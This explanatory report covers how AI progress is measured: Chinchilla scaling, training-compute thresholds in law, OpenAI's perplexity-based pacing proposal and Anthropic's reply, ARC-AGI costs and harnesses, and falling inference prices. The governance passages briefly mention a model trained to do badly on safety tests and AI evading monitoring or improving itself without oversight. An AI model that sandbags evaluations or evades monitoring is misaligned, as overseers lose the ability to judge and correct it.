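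The threshold for RSA-2048 is also out of date. Sevilla and Riedel set it at 4,100 based on the number of logical qubits that algorithms needed at the time, but Gidney's million-qubit machine has only 252 GLQs. At the growth rate implied by Sevilla and Riedel's two median dates, lowering the threshold to 252 makes the median almost seven years earlier, at about 2043. Slower hardware pushes the date back, by an amount that depends on whether Willow or Helios is the better guide.

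Other methods give dates decades apart. Proctor and colleagues estimate that QUOPS scores have doubled every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM, and that at these rates they would be high enough for useful problems between 2050 and 2070. But these scores come from machines without error correction, which will reach their limit long before then. In their roadmaps, companies assume that error-corrected machines will replace them much sooner. Quantinuum aims for fault-tolerant computing by 2029, according to Thailand Business News' *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*. In its 2023 roadmap, since revised, IBM promised 100 million gates on 200 qubits in 2029 and a billion gates on 2,000 qubits by 2033. The 2033 machine would have more than the 1,399 logical qubits in Gidney's design, but probably slightly too few gates.

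The roadmaps are targets set by companies with a commercial interest in the technology, and the record of error-corrected machines is too short to extrapolate from. An error-corrected machine that outscores every uncorrected one on the same benchmark would be an early sign that the roadmaps are realistic. Proctor and colleagues project that a machine with 20 to 30 logical qubits, made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, could do that comfortably.

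## Model size and training compute as measures of AI

Developers of language models used to advertise size, much as makers of quantum computers did. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, and could translate or answer questions after seeing only a few examples. The same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that prediction errors fell smoothly as models grew.

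For a while, parameter count was a fair guide to progress. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens. A model with twice the parameters therefore took about twice the compute to train.

### The trillion-parameter models of 2021

In January 2021, Google described the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion, in June, and Alibaba reported a 10-trillion-parameter version of its M6 model later that year.

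These models use a design called mixture of experts. Many of their layers contain alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few of them to process each token. Google's GLaM, from December 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only about 97 billion for any one token. It had seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but did about half as much arithmetic per token.

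The parameters that a mixture-of-experts model leaves idle on one token still help, because other tokens use them. Such a model usually does better than an ordinary (dense) model with the same number of active parameters, and worse than a dense model with the same total number. So neither the total nor the active parameter count is enough to compare the two designs.

### The Chinchilla experiment

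In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, exposed a different problem with dense models when they studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan had recommended in 2020 that developers use most of any increase in computing to enlarge the model. With ten times the computing, they would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

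The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest error at each level of computing. They also fixed nine computing budgets and varied the size within each. Small models lacked capacity and large ones saw too little text, so the error traced a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

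loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the model's average prediction error per token, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the errors due to limited size and limited text. The paper's fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For two models that used the same amount of computing, they give:

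| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Error due to limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, was mainly short of training text. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, and their values still predicted a gain from switching to Chinchilla, but about half as large.

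All three methods implied that model size and training text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing. A developer who followed Kaplan's rule through a thousandfold increase would end up with a model about five times too large. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training and is usually lowered gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, so runs on less text stopped while the adjustments were still large and performed worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

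DeepMind then built Chinchilla to test the prediction. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, on all but one of the common-sense tests. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would be 63.4% in June 2023, a level Chinchilla passed in March 2022.

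The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and because DeepMind could afford only one such pair of large runs. Still, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test at a quarter of the size, so size alone was clearly a poor guide to performance.

### Counting operations instead

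Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, takes both size and text into account. For most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In training, as in generating text, running a token through the model takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, an eighth less than the figure DeepMind used, so it is accurate enough for comparing models whose training compute differs severalfold. For a mixture of experts, the formula counts only the active parameters.

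The table applies the formula to sizes and token counts that developers published. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and shows each model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 104 |
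| GLaM (2021) | 97 billion of 1.2 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 3.5 × 10²³ | 109 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 0.27 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 110 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 117 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137 |

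The scores of the four oldest models have uncertainty ranges more than 25 points wide, so their ranking is unreliable. Training compute explains how Meta's Llama 3 8B can compete with models many times its size. But DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored nine points higher, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, against 20 for Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and developers also have to pay for running the model. Processing 10 trillion tokens for users with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice what Chinchilla's training took. A developer who expects many users therefore does better with a smaller model trained on more text. After 2022,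 a lower parameter count could be a sign of a better product. Developers also became more secretive, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size in 2023.

### What compute leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts problems and training rewards successful attempts. A full count of training operations can include this later stage, but an estimate based on the size of the text collection leaves it out.

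Even a full count of training operations omits the computing a model uses to answer. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A 10,000-token response uses about 20 times as much computing as a 500-token one from the same model.

Training compute can fall while ability rises, so measuring progress by compute can make an improvement look like a step backwards. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

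### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI made the first widely cited estimate in 2020, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

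*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed the period's main inventions from small models and measured how much efficiency each had contributed. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from published work that other inventions added less than another tenfold, so the total was less than a hundredfold.

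Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If a new design is twice as efficient as an old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it is 256 times as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP. With such effects included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to transformers. This figure is rough because it extrapolates from small experiments to much larger scales, but the gap between small and large models is hard to explain otherwise.

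Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency to get "effective compute", which assumes that each would continue without the other. If the efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms, and developers of small models would have gained far less than the 8-month figure suggests.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have used training compute to identify potentially dangerous AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of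 10²⁶ operations, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law passed in September 2025 uses the same threshold and explicitly includes compute for reinforcement learning.

Such thresholds are practical because a developer has to plan a training run in advance and so knows the approximate compute before the model exists, while nobody can test the model's abilities until after training. Compute is also hard to hide. If an H100 chip sustains 40% of its 16-bit peak, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips, and a run that size leaves invoices and electricity bills. A developer could much more easily train a model to do badly on a safety test than hide the compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute on these grounds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer inspection,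 but advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. The two models compared above support this. By the formula, Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is above the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V3's is a third of it, although DeepSeek-V3 is the more capable model. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold, but would include operations the chips never performed.

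The meaning of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has kept halving every 8 months, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about an eleventh of that in December 2026. Growing training budgets also bring ordinary models above the threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025.

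The EU's lawmakers anticipated some of the problems with a compute threshold. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself. These provisions make the threshold defensible as a filter, but regulators need some other measure of capability to correct it.

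### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure based on perplexity, which reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute. A model's prediction error on each token of a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss in the Chinchilla formula is the average of these errors, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.8 means a perplexity of e^1.8, or about 6, so the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among six equally likely tokens.

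Perplexities are comparable only on the same text split into the same tokens. A model whose tokens average 4 bytes and whose loss is 2.0 per token has a loss of 0.50 per byte. Another model with 5-byte tokens and a loss of 2.4 per token has a higher perplexity (11 against 7.4) but a lower loss per byte (0.48), so it predicts the text better.

Lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct predictions either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. For example, two models might each make ten predictions, with two options each time. The first gives the right option a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all ten right, and its perplexity is 1.96. The second gives the right option 90% nine times and 40% once, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.20.

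### OpenAI's figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished code from the company's codebase. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track.

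overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

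The loss gives a very different history from benchmarks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. This is slightly overstated, because better pretraining can also let a company reach the same loss with a cheaper model, and GPT-4o cost much less to use than GPT-4. But the loss alone would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models.

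The sudden acceleration could be partly an artefact of the test. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that recent models train more on code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured perplexity on web text, code and other material and found similar results for all three. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it, because Ivanov tested openly available models, not OpenAI's.

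### The dispute over pacing

Pachocki wanted to use the measure to slow AI development when necessary. Laboratories would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this part of a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

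*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Under the plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

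Anthropic replied on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, by then its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, he saw three drawbacks to using loss as the basis for a limit.

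The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

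Kaplan also objects that developers can change the figure by changing how they organise training or format the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Even when two companies report honestly, their figures are not directly comparable, because each measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

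The remaining drawback of a limit is that laboratories that could not lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous route. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that these laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. For 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted the score on Epoch AI's index from the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% range: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the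 speed of progress. An actual limit would probably slow progress less, for the reason Kaplan gives: the developers of the models in the sample were free to improve pretraining, so they had less need to find other ways to make progress.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes directly limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. This would cover reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit misses. It would not stop a company from getting more capability from the same compute, which a perplexity limit would catch if the gain came in pretraining. The proposal also depends on separating capability research from a company's other work. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability research so that companies can't escape the limit by relabelling their projects.

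Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than they appear to in their exchange, since Pachocki's limits already included measurements other than loss. Kaplan has offered to share data with OpenAI and wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger Kaplan most wants to avoid, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. They are also much harder to measure than loss, which a laboratory can calculate from any text its model has not seen.

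## ARC-AGI: scores with and without their cost

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle benchmarks that test how well a system handles problems unlike those it has practised. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, now runs the series and publishes the cost of a result alongside the score.

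### The puzzles

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one easy puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines on a black background, and the second grids are the same except that yellow fills each closed outline. The new grid has more outlines, some with gaps. Most people quickly see that only the closed ones should be filled.

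The puzzles need only basic ideas such as shape and number, so a model gains little from having read a lot. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles and together solved all of them. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the average test-taker scored only 60%.

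Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although simple programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50%.

### The o3 result of December 2024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, had scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts at each, and about 170 times the computing, it scored 87.5%.

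The model used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the cheaper run and 57 million in the other. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to assume one, and it later changed the assumption twice:

| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 |
| $600 (March 2025, price of o1-pro) | $201 | $34,200 |
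| $80 (December 2025, price of o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

The first price can be calculated from the $6,677 bill for 400 public puzzles that Willison (2024) noted at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. The estimated cost then rose tenfold and later fell by almost 90%, although the model and its answers did not change. One row of ARC Prize's table, for six attempts at the public puzzles, still uses the March price.

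At the current estimate, the extra attempts cost $453,000 and solved about 12 more puzzles. That is roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

Some news coverage gave the cost of the cheaper run, which Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* put at $17 to $20 a puzzle. But ARC Prize had published no dollar figure for the 87.5% run, only how much more computing it used than the cheaper one, so readers saw the higher score without its cost. Reports of possible higher costs, such as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, came months later.

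OpenAI never sold the preview version of o3 that earned these scores. It confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training.

Even so, most of the jump was real. The cheaper run beat GPT-4o by 70 points, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to that level.

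### The price of the same score

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The cost of scoring about 88% fell 6,800-fold in roughly 18 months, or about 360-fold a year. If ARC Prize had kept its March 2025 price for o3, the drop would be about 1,400-fold a year.

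The cost of matching o3's other score, 75.7%, fell far more slowly. That run cost $27 a puzzle, and Opus 4.8 beat it for $0.67, a 40-fold fall, or about 12-fold a year. This is a minimum, because Opus 4.8 scored 12 points higher than o3 and a weaker model might have matched o3 for less.

For most purposes the lower rate is the better guide. The higher rate is measured from a run in which OpenAI paid 170 times as much to score 12 points higher, so a large part of the fall in cost came from no longer needing such a wasteful method. Both rates also apply to a type of puzzle that developers had good reason to train for, and prices across the wider market may have fallen at different rates.

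### Reading the cost-performance frontier

After the o3 result, ARC Prize required every reported result to include efficiency. Its main chart plots score against cost per task. *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* justifies this by arguing that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. Plotting cost also prevents a developer from winning just by spending more.

A system stays on the cost-performance frontier only until another beats it on both measures, as six results on ARC-AGI-2 show:

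| System | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier, December 2025 | On the frontier, about June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry | 24% | $0.20 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | yes | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | $30 | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 | not yet released | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 | not yet released | yes |
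| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 | not yet released | yes |

The first three results come from ARC Prize's review of 2025. Opus 4.8 at low effort was cheaper and better than two of those systems, so it removed both from the frontier. It could not displace the competition entry, which was worse but cost an eighth as much. (The entry also faced a different set of hidden puzzles, so its place is approximate.)

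The lowest price in the table for a score of at least 54% fell from $30 to $1.68 in half a year. A list of record scores would show only a rise from 54% to 72%.

A system on the frontier isn't necessarily a good buy. High effort costs 15% more than medium effort and scores only 0.4 points higher, a difference that chance could reverse. A system's position on the frontier also depends on price lists, as the changing cost estimates for o3 show.

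Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. The released version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in spring 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### More reasoning, lower accuracy

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to AI agents. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models using the same agent software.

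Plotting accuracy against tokens as well as dollars separates changes in efficiency from changes in price. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Many buyers would choose o4-mini even though it would rank lower by score.

Kapoor and colleagues varied reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and at high effort, and o4-mini at low and high effort. Surprisingly, in most cases more effort lowered accuracy, even though it cost more.

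*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a separate study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor extra attempts reliably helped. According to that study, this was because agents stopped benefiting from more reasoning once their working memory filled up, and because they often couldn't tell which of several attempts had succeeded. Identifying the successful attempt may be easier on ARC puzzles, where a solver can check a proposed rule against the example pairs. This could be one reason why o3 gained from 1,024 attempts.

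The evidence on effort comes from three 2025 models, so it supports testing each setting but not a general rule. A newer model showed almost the opposite pattern on ARC-AGI-3.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols and must work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

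The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that an average tester would score about 48%.

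A model's score also depends heavily on the harness, the software around it. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the history when it grows too long.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

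In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
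| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

On the standard harness, maximum effort gave the best score at the lowest cost, presumably because a model that thinks more per move wastes fewer moves. Every Provider Adapter run cost less and scored higher than every standard run, so no standard run is on the frontier. The best result cost $18,800, which would pay for over 1,000 attempts by people at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers.

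ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a like-for-like comparison, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with it. The standard harness measures, among other things, how well a model decides what to write down. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with the features in the other setup, so a test without them measures a product that few customers use.

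Both arguments are sound, but for different purposes. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for a buyer, but someone studying how well models manage their own memory learns more from the standard score, because the leading models' Provider Adapter scores are nearly perfect and no longer separate them.

The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, almost nine points above Astra. ARC Prize's results page, which appears to list each model's better setup, puts Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, behind Astra.

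With a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejects software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all customers. This rule is sensible because results from a harness written for these games are little evidence of how a model would do on any other task.

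OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score. Many outlets compared that with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and TNW admits that it did the same. On the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in two months. The best score on that harness went from under 1% in March to 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 79% in November, so progress was rapid even without the change of harness.

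### Does the early price matter?

One objection to reporting cost alongside scores is that the first price of an ability hardly matters, because it soon falls. o3 supports this objection. In December 2024 ARC Prize told readers to expect such systems to compete with human labour on cost fairly soon, and within about 18 months a model could match o3's best score of 87.5% for a seventh of the $5 that a person cost. Readers who dismissed o3's score as too expensive to matter missed an early sign that the ability would become cheap.

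The objection therefore holds for forecasts of whether an ability will be widely affordable in several years. It also holds where a single success is worth a lot. A company would pay $4,560 for a valuable discovery, and a criminal might pay that for a working cyberattack. In such cases, the best score at any price is the right measure, even if the price never falls.

To predict when people will adopt a system, a forecaster needs both its starting price and the rate at which that price falls, and early on the rate is mostly a guess. If the price falls 12-fold each year, a cost of $27 reaches $5 in about eight months, while a cost of $4,560 takes two years and nine months. At 360-fold a year, the higher cost reaches $5 in 14 months.

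Cost also matters when extrapolating a trend in scores. If part of a rise came from spending 170 times as much, more spending can't easily produce the next rise, because another 170-fold increase would have brought o3's cost to about $775,000 a puzzle. Comparing systems at a fixed budget removes the effect of increased spending.

A falling price for last year's score also doesn't imply that the best current systems will be cheap. Developers can spend the savings on more reasoning or harder tasks, as ARC Prize's bills for Astra suggest. The price of solving a 2019 puzzle is therefore poor evidence of what a company should budget to run the strongest model available in 2028.

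## How fast AI is getting cheaper

On ARC puzzles, the price of reaching one score fell about 12-fold a year, while the price of reaching a higher score fell 360-fold a year. Published estimates for AI in general vary even more, from a 7% fall per year to a 900-fold fall. The estimates differ mostly because they track different prices. Some follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while others follow the list prices of every model on sale. They also differ in whether they measure the price per token or the cost of a finished task.

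### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, across six benchmarks and many score thresholds. They took an older model's score as a threshold, noted each later model that reached it at a lower price per token, and fitted a trend to those prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell about 40-fold a year.

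The price series behind both extremes end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024. The 9-fold rate is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Matching it had cost $3.25 eighteen months earlier. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and that had cost $7.50 only seven months earlier. The hundredfold difference between the two rates comes from where each series starts and how long it runs. The 900-fold figure extends seven months of prices, from four models, to a full year, and no price in the data fell that far in a year. Cottier and colleagues doubted that the fastest rates would last.

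A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) ran eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task and found that in 32% of the pairs of models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens.

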